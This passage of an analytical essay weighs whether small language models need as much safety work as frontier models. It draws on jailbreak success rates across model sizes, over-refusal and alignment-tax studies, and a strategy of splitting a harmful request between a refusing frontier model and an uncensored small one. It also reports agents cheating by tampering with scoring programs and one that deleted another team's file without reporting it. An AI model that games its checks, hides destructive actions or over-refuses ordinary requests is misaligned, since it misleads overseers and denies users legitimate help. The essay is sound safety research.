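The argument assumes that safety work is expensive, and this is clearly true of uplift trials. The laboratory study ran for 39 four-hour sessions with 153 people, or almost 24,000 hours if everyone attended every session. For the Amazon trial, Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants. They also needed 46 technical experts and 32 experts in subjects such as terrorism and law enforcement, with at least four ratings for every plan. They list the cost of expert graders as a serious obstacle to running such studies at scale. No developer could run trials like these for every small model it releases.

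Refusal training is far easier to repeat. For Beam, Reflection AI trained a separate version of the model for safety and alignment, then merged what it had learned into the final model. Safety examples made up only 1.6% of that version's fine-tuning data and 5% of its reinforcement learning mixture. These shares suggest that safety examples need only a small part of the computing time, though they don't include staff time or the cost of buying examples from contractors.

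Applying the last premise, that the work should go where it prevents the most harm, means comparing how much harm the next round of work would prevent on each model, rather than how dangerous each model is overall. Suppose a frontier model would cause 100 units of harm with no safety work and a small model would cause 10, and that each round of work takes the same effort and halves the remaining harm. The first four rounds on the frontier model prevent 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 units. A fifth would prevent only about 3, while a first round on the small model would prevent 5.

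The developer in this example should give the small model one round before giving the frontier model a fifth. The small model would still get less work overall, which is consistent with the argument.

The example also assumes the work is equally effective on both models, which may be wrong. When Reflection replaced a safety model of 100 billion parameters with one of 501 billion, using the same data and method, over-refusal fell by nearly half, although refusal of harmful requests became slightly worse. A smaller model may therefore need extra work to reach the same balance. But both of Reflection's models are far larger than one that runs on a phone, so this is only weak evidence about small models.

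### Meta's inference from large models to small ones

Developers can save money on uplift tests by testing only their largest models and applying the results to the rest. For example, Meta tested the 70B and 405B Llama 3.1 models for chemical and biological weapons uplift. In the Llama 3.2 model card, Meta describes the 1B and 3B models as "smaller and less capable derivatives" of Llama 3.1 and concludes that the earlier testing covers them too.

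For cyberattacks, Meta relied on two studies of the 405B model. One tested whether the model made people better or faster at hacking, and the other tested whether it could carry out a ransomware attack by itself.

If a large model offers too little uplift to matter for a given harm, so does a small model that is no more capable at anything relevant to that harm. Anyone who could succeed with the small model could do at least as well with the large one.

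This condition probably held for Llama 3.2. The 1B and 3B models scored 57% and 66% on the WMDP biology questions, while the 70B and 405B models that Meta had tested scored 83% and 85%. The gaps in chemistry and cybersecurity were also large. Meta made the small models by pruning (cutting parts out of a larger model) and then distillation, so they are unlikely to have dangerous knowledge that the larger models lack.

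Even within a model family, though, a small model can equal or beat a larger one on some tasks. In Meta's own results, the 3B model tied with the 8B model on the GPQA science test and beat it at summarizing, and the 1B model was slightly ahead of the 8B at rewriting text. The differences are small. Rewriting text is much of what a spammer needs, although it won't help anyone make a weapon.

The developer also has to test the large model without its refusals. Otherwise the large model may look harmless only because it refuses, while a small model that knows less but complies more could still be a problem. Dombrowski and colleagues note that Meta published neither the methods nor the results of its weapons tests. As far as they know, Meta did not try to remove the models' safeguards first. The conclusion about Llama 3.2 1B is still very plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

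The inference fails when the small model comes from a later generation. Gemma 4 E2B is better at mathematics and programming than the much larger Gemma 3 27B, so Google could not safely assume that the 27B model's old cyber test results also held for E2B.

The argument also fails for anything that depends on how a model behaves rather than what it can do. Meta warns that systems using smaller models will have "a different alignment profile" and a different tradeoff between safety and helpfulness. The Qwen results show how large the difference can be. A developer therefore can't assume that a small model will refuse as reliably as a larger one from the same family, or respond as well to a user in distress.

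Finally, finding that the large model is dangerous doesn't show whether the small one is. This was not an issue for Meta in 2024, but it is for a company whose best model can now help someone make a weapon. That company has to test its small models separately or protect them as if they were dangerous too.

### Harms that need little capability

Uplift is a useful idea when a malicious person faces a difficult task, but many harmful tasks are easy. Meta's usage policy for Llama 3.2 forbids harassment, spam and fake reviews as well as work on weapons. Most people can write a cruel message or a fake review without help, so a small model and a frontier model both provide close to zero uplift on a single message. Both models add speed, and a small model that runs on a laptop at almost no cost may add nearly as much as a frontier model. The total harm then depends on how many people use the model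 and how often.

Uplift is also the wrong measure when nobody is trying to cause harm, such as when a chatbot encourages a suicidal user to end their life. A small model's low uplift is therefore no reason to test it less for this kind of failure.

Persuasion is a harder task, so one might expect large models to have a big advantage. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 19 models and almost 77,000 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation with a model that was trying to change their minds. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no conversation.

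Larger models were more persuasive on average, with each tenfold increase in training compute adding about 1.6 percentage points to the change in opinion. But post-training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same estimated scale differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently.

The researchers also tried to make Llama 3.1 8B more persuasive. At each turn, the model wrote at least 12 replies, and a reward model chose the one it predicted would change the person's mind the most. This raised the model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. On the study's overall trend, a gain that large would otherwise take more than 50 times the training compute.

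The result is a real problem for the premise that uplift rises with capability, but it doesn't show that a small model can match a large one by itself. The reward model, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on more than 56,000 conversations, chose the replies throughout. The researchers also tried only fine-tuning the open models on successful conversations, which would have made them persuasive without outside help if it had worked, but they found no significant improvement.

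The study also compared persuasive conversations with a model to no persuasive conversation, so it didn't measure how much a model would add to what a skilled human campaigner could do. Still, a developer that judged Llama 3.1 8B only by its size would have underestimated how persuasive someone else could make it.

### Specialized and combined models

A small model may also be much better at one task than its general scores suggest, as Haiku 5.5 was at predicting RNA properties. The effect of specialist training seems to depend on the task. It did little for the hacking skills of gpt-oss, because that model's main weaknesses were general, but it may do more for a narrow task that needs neither long planning nor broad knowledge. A developer that trains a small model for a sensitive specialty should test the model on that specialty rather than rely on its overall tier.

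People can also use a small model together with a stronger one. Someone planning an attack might ask a frontier model only for the parts that look harmless, and use a small model with no refusals for the rest. Wallace and colleagues had a similar strategy in mind when they compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had no refusals. They treated it as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from o3 by using jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into safe-looking pieces. If the attacker already has access to a frontier model, the small model's uplift is

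P(success with both models) − P(success with the frontier model alone)

A small model's contribution to an attack could be substantial even if the model would be almost useless by itself, because it may supply the one part that a frontier model refuses to provide. Researchers have little direct evidence of how often this works. Zhang and colleagues let participants combine several models, partly because a real attacker could, but compared these participants only with people who had no models. Their result therefore doesn't show how much combining the models added.

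More refusal training on one new small model would do little to stop such an attacker. As Wallace and colleagues note, people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, and the attacker could use one of those instead. The frontier developer has a better chance of stopping the attack, because the hardest parts of the work still go through its servers, where it can look for suspicious patterns across a user's requests.

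## How safety test results vary with model size

Uplift depends on a model's capabilities, but an ordinary user gets it only if the model complies with the request. Large models usually comply less often than small ones when the attack is simple. With more complicated attacks, the difference shrinks and sometimes reverses. Among small models, training seems to affect compliance more than size does.

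Early studies disagreed about how safety varies with model size. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers attack Anthropic models with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Among models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack successfully. The other types, including plain language models with no safety training, showed no clear trend, so size seemed to help only when combined with training.

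*HarmBench* (2024), by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, compared 33 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters and became a standard test. As Pal (2026) notes in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, it found no link between size and resistance to attack within a model family, and attributed this to the greater influence of training data and methods. But none of the models it tested was small enough to run comfortably on a phone.

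### The same attacks on small and large models

Pal tested twelve models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Pal first gave each model 400 plain harmful requests, divided equally among cybercrime, misinformation, fraud, harassment and topics close to weapons of mass destruction. Pal then put the same requests inside published jailbreak templates. An automated judge decided whether the model had complied with each request.

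| Model | Parameters | Plain requests | Jailbreak templates | Templates, minus incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 39.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 40.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2B | 16.8% | 65.2% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8B | 4.8% | 25.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 38.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47B | 6.0% | 41.0% | 35.2% |
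| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 1.8% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | unpublished | 2.0% | 13.4% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | unpublished | 1.8% | 9.4% | 8.8% |

In the Qwen family, the attack success rate with templates falls from 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. The Llama models show a similar decline. Sampling error is at most about 5 percentage points either way, which is far too small to explain these differences.

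The templates raised the attack success rate by 59 percentage points for the smallest Qwen model and by 11 for the largest. Percentage-point increases tend to be larger for models that already fail more often, so Pal also compared the odds of failure, p / (1 − p), where p is the attack success rate. The templates multiplied these odds by 18 for the smallest Qwen model and by 8 for the largest, with a range of about 6 to 18 across all twelve models. The average difference between small and large models nearly disappeared when Pal corrected for a plausible rate of judging errors.

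A developer that tested these models with only plain requests would therefore have ranked them almost correctly but badly underestimated how often each one fails. Qwen2.5-7B complied with fewer than one in ten plain requests, but with about half of the same requests when they were put inside templates.

These results don't establish that size itself makes the difference. Pal ran the small models locally in a compressed form and reached the large ones through online services, which may add their own filters. The models also used different settings for choosing each next word. The larger models tend to be newer or better trained, and the Llama comparison mixes two generations. Pal could have separated some of these effects by running the same model both locally in compressed form and through an online service, but did not.

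Mixtral-8x7B also fits the trend poorly. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token, so its high rate is less surprising if only active parameters are counted. But DeepSeek-V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, and it is among the most resistant models in the table. Mixtral is the oldest of the twelve, and its age may explain its high rate as much as its size does.

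### Little trend among small models

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied small models much more closely. They tested 59 models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, on 70 harmful questions using 12 attack methods. The simplest method was to ask the question directly.

For 61% of the models, the average attack success rate across the 12 methods was above 40%. More than a third of the models complied with over half of the direct questions. So most of these models are easy to misuse, but the smallest were no worse than the rest. The rank correlation between size and average attack success was +0.11, on a scale from −1 to +1, and was not statistically significant.

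The larger models in the group did significantly worse against two of the more elaborate attacks, with correlations of +0.44 and +0.50 between model size and failure rate. On one of these attacks, the failure rate rose from 34% for SmolLM2-360M to 61% for SmolLM2-1.7B. Wang and colleagues think the larger models fail more often because they are better at understanding and following complicated instructions.

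The tests also included two models with more than 10 billion parameters. StableLM-2-12B complied with 19% of the direct questions, compared with 76% for the 1.6-billion-parameter chat model in the same family. Averaged over all the attacks, the rates were much closer, at 51% for the larger model and 68% for the smaller one. In the Qwen3 family, the average compliance rate was 45% at 0.6 billion parameters, 50% at 1.7 billion, and 41% at both 4 billion and 14 billion.

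### Why the studies disagree

The two studies tested several of the same models, but their results often differ even on those. The table gives the attack success rates for plain requests and human-written templates, along with Wang and colleagues' average over all 12 methods.

| Model | Pal, plain | Pal, templates | Wang and colleagues, plain | Wang and colleagues, templates | Wang and colleagues, all methods |
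|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 12.9% | 14.9% | 40.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 21.4% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.8% | 65.2% | 11.4% | 37.7% | 38.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 27.1% | 16.9% | 39.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.8% | 25.4% | 20.0% | 28.0% | 36.1% |

Llama-3.2-1B failed on 66% of Pal's templated requests and 7% of Wang and colleagues'. It was less safe than the 3-billion-parameter model in Pal's test, but safer on every measure in the table in Wang and colleagues' study. The requests, templates and judges all differed, so neither figure can be treated as the model's general attack success rate.

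The results on size differ partly because the studies covered different ranges. Pal's rates fall most between the small models and those with about 70 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues tested no models in that upper range. A steep decline above 7 billion parameters is compatible with no trend below 5 billion, but it is harder to reconcile with HarmBench, which found no trend between 7 billion and 70 billion.

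The type of attack may matter here. Pal used fixed templates, while HarmBench also used automated methods that optimize the prompt against the model. Pal cites a study by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) in which the success rate of one such method rose from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion, in a family of models distilled from DeepSeek. Larger models may be better at recognizing known tricks but no better at resisting attacks designed for them.

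Wang and colleagues' correlation pools models from companies that put a lot of work into safety with models from research projects that may have put in very little. This difference in effort could hide a modest effect of size. A comparison within one model family avoids much of this problem, but it usually includes only two or three models.

Compression could also make Pal's small models look worse, because all of them ran with 4-bit parameters. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), cited by Pal, suggest that this kind of compression usually preserves refusals better than pruning does. Compression is probably not the main cause of a gap as large as the Qwen family's, though Pal had no uncompressed small models to compare.

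### What the judges count as success

Judges can also differ widely about the same answers. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 330 answers that GPT-4o mini gave to jailbreak prompts, leaving out explicit refusals. They counted an attack as successful only if the model understood the harmful request and answered it completely, and 22% of the answers met that standard. One published judging method labeled none of the answers as successes, and another labeled about 92% as successes.

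The HarmBench judge that Wang and colleagues used did better but still made many mistakes. On JailMeter's 330 answers, it identified 85% of the real successes, but only 53% of the answers it labeled as successes were complete answers to the request. If it made the same mistakes on small models' answers, many of the apparent successes would be harmless. However, the test set contained only difficult cases from one model, so these error rates may not apply elsewhere.

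Errors by an automated judge can affect some models' results more than others. In Pal's study, a person rechecked about 80 of each model's answers. The person's agreement with the judge, adjusted for chance, was 0.91 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The judge was generally least reliable on the models that seemed least safe.

Many of the answers that are hard to classify are incoherent. A small model may start to comply, then produce a mixture of fragments. Pal's judge sometimes counted these as successes, and 31% of the smallest Qwen model's answers to the templates were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance.

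To see how much this could matter, Pal subtracted every incoherent answer from the attack success rate (last column of the first table). Some of those answers were probably never counted as successes, so the correction is probably too large. It lowers the average from 61% to 40% for small models other than Phi-3.5-mini, and from 18% to 16% for large models. Small models still have a much higher average than large ones, but the trend among the small models almost disappears. Qwen2.5-0.5B is at 39.7% and Qwen2.5-7B, with fourteen times as many parameters, is at 38.9%. On this point Pal's results agree quite well with those of Wang and colleagues.

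Incoherence can also make a small model look safer than it is. Huang and colleagues retested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models with their stricter criterion. Newer models generally resisted better, but attacks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models than on larger ones because the smaller models failed to follow complex instructions and went off topic. Wang and colleagues saw the same thing in the MobiLlama models, which complied with more than half of the direct questions, while an attack spread over several turns succeeded less than 10% of the time. Gemma-3-270M, one of the smallest models in their study, had the lowest average attack success rate and scored zero on two of the more elaborate attacks.

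A developer shouldn't count on this kind of protection, because it does nothing against someone who makes a harmful request directly, and it will fade as small models get better at following instructions. Neither study tested a small model as capable as Gemma 4 E2B.

### Phi-3.5-mini and the effect of training

Size alone did not determine how well models resisted attacks in Pal's template test. Phi-3.5-mini's attack success rate was less than half that of Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size, and about half that of Qwen2.5-7B, which is almost twice as large. Pal considers this lead unstable because it depends on how incoherent answers are scored. But with all those answers removed, Phi-3.5-mini's rate is still less than half that of every other small model.

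The stronger reason for caution is that Phi's lead was much smaller or absent under other attacks. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Phi-3.5-mini averaged 36.1% and Llama-3.2-3B averaged 39.3%, and Phi was clearly worse on the hand-written templates. Microsoft repeatedly red-teamed and retrained the Phi-3 family, which plausibly explains Phi's good results, but neither study isolates the effect of that work. In Pal's test, Phi was the only local model that always chose the most likely next word, which may have helped it refuse consistently.

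Pal also measured how far apart two of the models' internal activations were when they refused and when they complied. For Phi-3.5-mini, the separation fell from 6.8 standard deviations on plain requests to 4.0 on templates. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, it fell from 1.6 to 0.4, which made the two states almost indistinguishable. This is consistent with Phi having learned a more robust distinction, but Phi is also more than seven times as large, so a comparison with Llama-3.2-3B would have been more informative.

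Comparing models of the same size shows the effect of training more directly. Wang and colleagues tested seven chat versions of TinyLlama, each with 1.1 billion parameters, and found average attack success rates from 26% to 59%. Additional training can also make a model less safe. The version of MiniCPM-2B with only supervised fine-tuning averaged 42%, while the version that also went through direct preference optimization averaged 61%, possibly because the preference data rewarded helpful answers more than refusals. Preference training therefore doesn't guarantee safety unless the data contains enough good safety examples.

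Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training, in which a model practices giving safe responses to attacks, improved resistance to similar attacks but helped much less against attacks spread over several turns. A small model can thus benefit from more safety work, but the developer has to test the model on attacks that were not in the training data.

Some of the differences between models are due to chance. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied 150 models with 1 billion parameters each, all trained on the same safety data. The models came from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset and two post-training runs per pretraining run. The choice of dataset accounted for 49% of the variation in how often a model failed, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the random order of the post-training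 examples for 19%.

Chang and colleagues estimate that testing a single model gives its dataset's average failure rate with a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. If large models vary by a similar amount, the difference between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B is far too large to be explained by this random variation. But a three-point difference, such as Phi's lead over Llama-3.2-3B in Wang and colleagues' average, could easily be explained by it.

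The most effective attacks also change from one pretraining run to the next. Out of 91 attack templates, the same one was most effective against both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. A developer therefore can't assume that the attacks that matter most for one model will matter most for the next, and has to repeat at least some of the red-teaming for each model.

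The study also shows that automated judges can overstate failure rates. Its judge missed many refusals and put the models' average failure rate at 52.8%. After checking a sample of the judge's labels by hand, Chang and colleagues reduced the estimate to 27.8%.

### Compliance and useful help

Even a perfect judge of compliance would not measure how much help a person gets. The expected number of useful harmful answers is

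requests × compliance rate × share of compliant answers that are useful

Suppose 1,000 people use a jailbreak template to ask for working malware. A small model complies 70% of the time and a large model 13% of the time, which is close to Pal's results for the smallest and largest Qwen models. If 2% of the small model's compliant answers work and half of the large model's do, 14 people get working malware from the small model and 65 get it from the large one, so the large model does more harm even though it refuses far more often.

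If the same people instead ask for an abusive message, nearly any fluent text will do, so perhaps 90% of the small model's compliant answers and all of the large model's are good enough. The small model then gives 630 people a usable message, and the large one 130. The usefulness figures are invented, but the reversal doesn't depend on their exact values.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence that small models' compliant answers are often poor. In the more vulnerable families, repetition typically made up more than 40% of the text in these answers, compared with less than 5% for the two larger models. When asked how to hurt someone, one TinyLlama model repeated a generic phrase and gave none of the details an attacker would want. But this evidence is mostly about weak or old models, and a fluent answer can also be wrong.

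JailMeter's stricter criterion doesn't fully solve this problem, because an answer can be complete, clear and false. Huang and colleagues describe an alternative from Nikolić and colleagues (2025), who trained models to refuse questions in subjects such as mathematics and then checked whether a jailbreak recovered the correct answer. The results are easy to verify, but harmless questions may not represent real malicious requests well. A strict criterion can also miss real harm, because half of a hateful message can still hurt the person who reads it, though half-finished laboratory instructions may be useless.

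Small models seem to refuse least reliably in areas where a useful answer often needs little expertise. In Pal's template tests, ten of the twelve models had higher attack success rates for cybercrime and fraud than for either misinformation or topics close to weapons of mass destruction. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded for 76% of the fraud requests and 25% of the weapons-related ones. Each category had only about 80 requests, so small differences mean little, but this one is well outside the margin of error. A developer that tested its small models only for help with weapons would miss their higher failure rates on cybercrime and fraud.

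People can also try again. If a large model complies on 13% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 75% chance of getting at least one compliant answer. Trying again helps much less when the model lacks the necessary knowledge. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), a security startup's public record of tests, gives a real example from a red-teaming contest that the startup held in November 2026. Only 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but 26% of the 4,508 participants broke a model at least once. For a difficult and very dangerous task, a low attack success rate is therefore weaker protection than a lack of capability.

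### Cheating by agents

Refusal tests cover harmful requests, but an agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, can also do damage when the request is ordinary. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one case, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

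Faisal reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, cheated in 62.8% of runs, while Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. These results don't establish that small models make less trustworthy agents, because the two models belong to different generations, and Google may have changed its training between them to discourage cheating. A fair test of size would compare models from the same generation with similar training and known parameter counts.

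Results can vary widely even within a generation. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice as often as Neon. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 0.8% and 1.1% of runs. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the developer seems to matter a lot, whatever the effect of size.

Cheating rates are also hard to measure. In its own tests, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an automated monitor to read an agent's reasoning and actions. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss some of the cheating. A developer that sells a small model as a cheap agent won't find this behavior with a refusal test. An agent with permission to delete files needs very little capability to delete another team's file.

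## What over-refusal costs a small model

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests or lose some of its ability to reason or write code. If these side effects are worse in small models than in large ones, a developer has a reason to give small models less safety training, even when the training is cheap.

### Why a small model might refuse more crudely

"How do I blow up a house?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?" share most of their words. To refuse only the first, a model has to work out what the user wants to do. A model with less capacity might learn a shortcut instead, such as refusing any request that contains "blow up", because the shortcut gives the right result on nearly all of its safety examples.

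In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found early evidence for this explanation. They trained preference models, also called reward models, on two sets of judgements, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. A preference model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. Larger preference models were better at both tasks at once and less sensitive to the exact mixture of data. This is only indirect evidence, because preference models grade answers and don't write them.

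### Over-refusal within model families

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest, which Microsoft ran on Phi-3, by hand in 2023. OR-Bench followed in 2024, with about 80,000 prompts written by language models. Both have become fairly easy. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same set of models on several benchmarks. On average, the models refused 12% of the safe XSTest prompts and 6% of the OR-Bench prompts, but 40% of the prompts in the paper's own new test.

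In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, several from the same families. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) compares two Gemma 3 models. The table shows how often each model refused harmless prompts.

| Source | Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | OR-Bench | Qwen2.5-7B: 0.80% | Qwen2.5-72B: 0.32% |
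| Al Hasan and Biswas | OR-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B: 3.67% | Llama-3.3-70B: 0.26% |
| *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* | OR-Bench, English | Gemma-3-12B: 0.31% | Gemma-3-27B: 0.32% |
| Zhang and colleagues | FalseReject | Llama-3.2-1B: 21.6% | Llama-3.1-405B: 43.7% |

Al Hasan and Biswas's results fit the capacity explanation, but the effect is much smaller than the differences between developers. Among their models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, refusal rates on OR-Bench ranged from 0.04% for Mistral-7B to 40.7% for Airavata-7B, a model from India. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model also complied with more of the harmful prompts than the 8-billion-parameter one (4.4% against 0.5%), so it may be more willing to answer prompts of any kind. Across all 21 models, over-refusal and compliance with harmful prompts were almost uncorrelated.

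The FalseReject result points the other way but has a similar problem. Llama-3.2-1B may refuse fewer harmless requests because it refuses less in general. In Pal's tests, it complied with far more plain harmful requests than Llama-3.1-70B did. Zhang and colleagues also kept only prompts that at least one model in a pool had refused, which may have made the test unusually hard for models like those in the pool.

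Other results are just as mixed. In *aiXamine* (2025), Llama-3.2-3B was better than the 1B model at answering safe prompts, and Qwen2.5-14B was better than the 7B. But the 3B model scored 93.8 overall, almost the same as ChatGPT-4o's 94.4. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested 16 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters by asking them to answer as people from various social groups. The choice of model mattered more than its size. Gemma-2-9B wrongly refused 13% of the prompts in one task, while the Qwen2.5 models, including the largest, refused almost none.

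These comparisons can't separate the effect of size from that of training, because developers may train the members of a family differently. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, came closer to separating them by training base models of different sizes on the same examples. They also tested whether the wording of refusals encourages shortcuts. They split each refusal in a public safety dataset into a stock apology ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and the reason for refusing, then trained some models on both parts and others on the reason alone. The table gives the share of safe XSTest prompts that each model answered.

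| Model | Trained on apology and reason | Trained on reason only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 47% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42% | 79% |

When the examples included the apologies, size made little difference, and the largest model did worst. Kim and Kim attribute this to a model seeing the same apology after many alarming prompts and learning to connect it with the alarming words. When the examples included only the reasons, all four models improved and the large ones overtook the small ones. The lead is small enough that chance could explain some of it, since XSTest has only 250 safe prompts. Still, the pattern makes sense if extra capacity helps mainly when the examples teach something better than a shortcut.

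The rates are much worse than those of commercial models, partly because the researchers used only 256 safety examples and counted partial refusals as failures. Meta's own chat version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of the same prompts.

### The alignment tax

The other cost is the alignment tax. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way to avoid it in reasoning models, defines it as

tax = reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it

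with no tax if the score stays the same or rises.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that simple alignment methods helped more as models grew and did not reduce the performance of large ones. Bai and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning from human feedback caused "severe 'alignment taxes'" in their smaller models, lowering their scores on a wide range of language tests, but raised the scores of their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. One likely reason is that larger models are less prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier.

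The result from Bai and colleagues is the best-known evidence that safety training harms small models, but it is weak evidence about current ones. They trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the safety examples may account for only part of the drop in performance. Small models now also learn from far more text, and often from a larger model's outputs.

In *STAR-1*, a more recent comparison, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five reasoning models, all distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on the same 1,000 safety examples. Each example includes written reasoning about a safety policy. The safety score is the average share of safe responses on four tests, and the reasoning score is the average result on five tests of mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge.

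| Parameters | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| 14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| 32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

Only the largest model improved at reasoning, which looks slightly like the 2022 result. But the smallest, the 1.5B model, lost just 1.2 points, less than the 7B and 14B models did, and its safety improved the most. Even that loss may be noise, because one of the five tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, and the 1.5B model answered two fewer of them correctly after training. That alone lowers its average by 1.3 points, more than the total loss.

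The type of safety data can matter far more than these differences in size. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that the average reasoning accuracy of s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, fell by about 7% after training on safety examples that included reasoning. It fell by about 31% after training on direct refusals, although these also made the model safer. A large model can therefore lose a lot of reasoning accuracy if it is trained to refuse without reasoning.

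*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists methods researchers have tried for reducing the tax. Some filter the safety examples more carefully, and one freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. These methods take extra work on each model, as did raising the share of ordinary data, which helped Llama-3.1-8B recover in the *A3* experiments.

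### When more refusals are worth it

Over-refusal matters so much because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a small model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. More safety tuning raises its refusal rate from 60% to 90% on harmful requests, but also from 0.5% to 2% on harmless ones.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 600 | 900 | +300 |
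| Harmless requests refused | 4,995 | 19,980 | +14,985 |

The model now blocks about 50 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. The tuning pays only if

H / c > (1 − p) × Δf / (p × Δd)

where H is the average harm of one harmful answer, c is the average cost of one needless refusal, p is the harmful share of requests, and Δd and Δf are the increases in correct and false refusals. With these numbers, the right-hand side is 49.95, so one harmful answer must do about 50 times as much harm as one needless refusal.

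If a needless refusal wastes 20 cents' worth of someone's time, the tuning breaks even only if the average harmful answer causes at least $10 of harm that a refusal would have prevented. Suppose one in 100,000 of a frontier model's harmful answers leads to a $100 million attack that would not otherwise have happened. The average harm is then $1,000, and the tuning is easily worth it. If only one in 100 million of the small model's harmful answers leads to such an attack, the average harm is $1, and the tuning costs more than it saves.

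This is probably the best argument for tuning small models less, because it holds even if the tuning is free. But it applies only to harms that depend on capability. A small model that encourages a suicidal user can do far more than $10 of harm, so the same tuning could easily be worthwhile for that kind of request.

The break-even ratio also depends heavily on the share of users' requests that are harmful. It falls to about 5 if one request in 100 is harmful and rises to about 500 if one in 10,000 is. A company that runs its model on its own servers can estimate this share from its traffic, but the developer of a model that runs offline mostly has to guess.

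Benchmark scores don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests in ordinary use, because researchers chose the prompts to look dangerous. In Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 3.7% of OR-Bench prompts but only 0.5% of those in BOLD, a set of mostly harmless prompts about people and groups drawn from Wikipedia. If 1% of harmless requests look alarming, and a model refuses 40% of those and none of the rest, it refuses 0.4% of harmless requests overall.

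Kim and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B on stock apologies without reasons. As they raised the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048, the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model answered fell from 48% to 16%. The added examples could improve safety very little, because the model already complied with only 2% to 3% of the harmful prompts. When they trained it on reasons, the same increase in data left the share of safe prompts answered almost unchanged, at about 70%.

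### Who bears the cost

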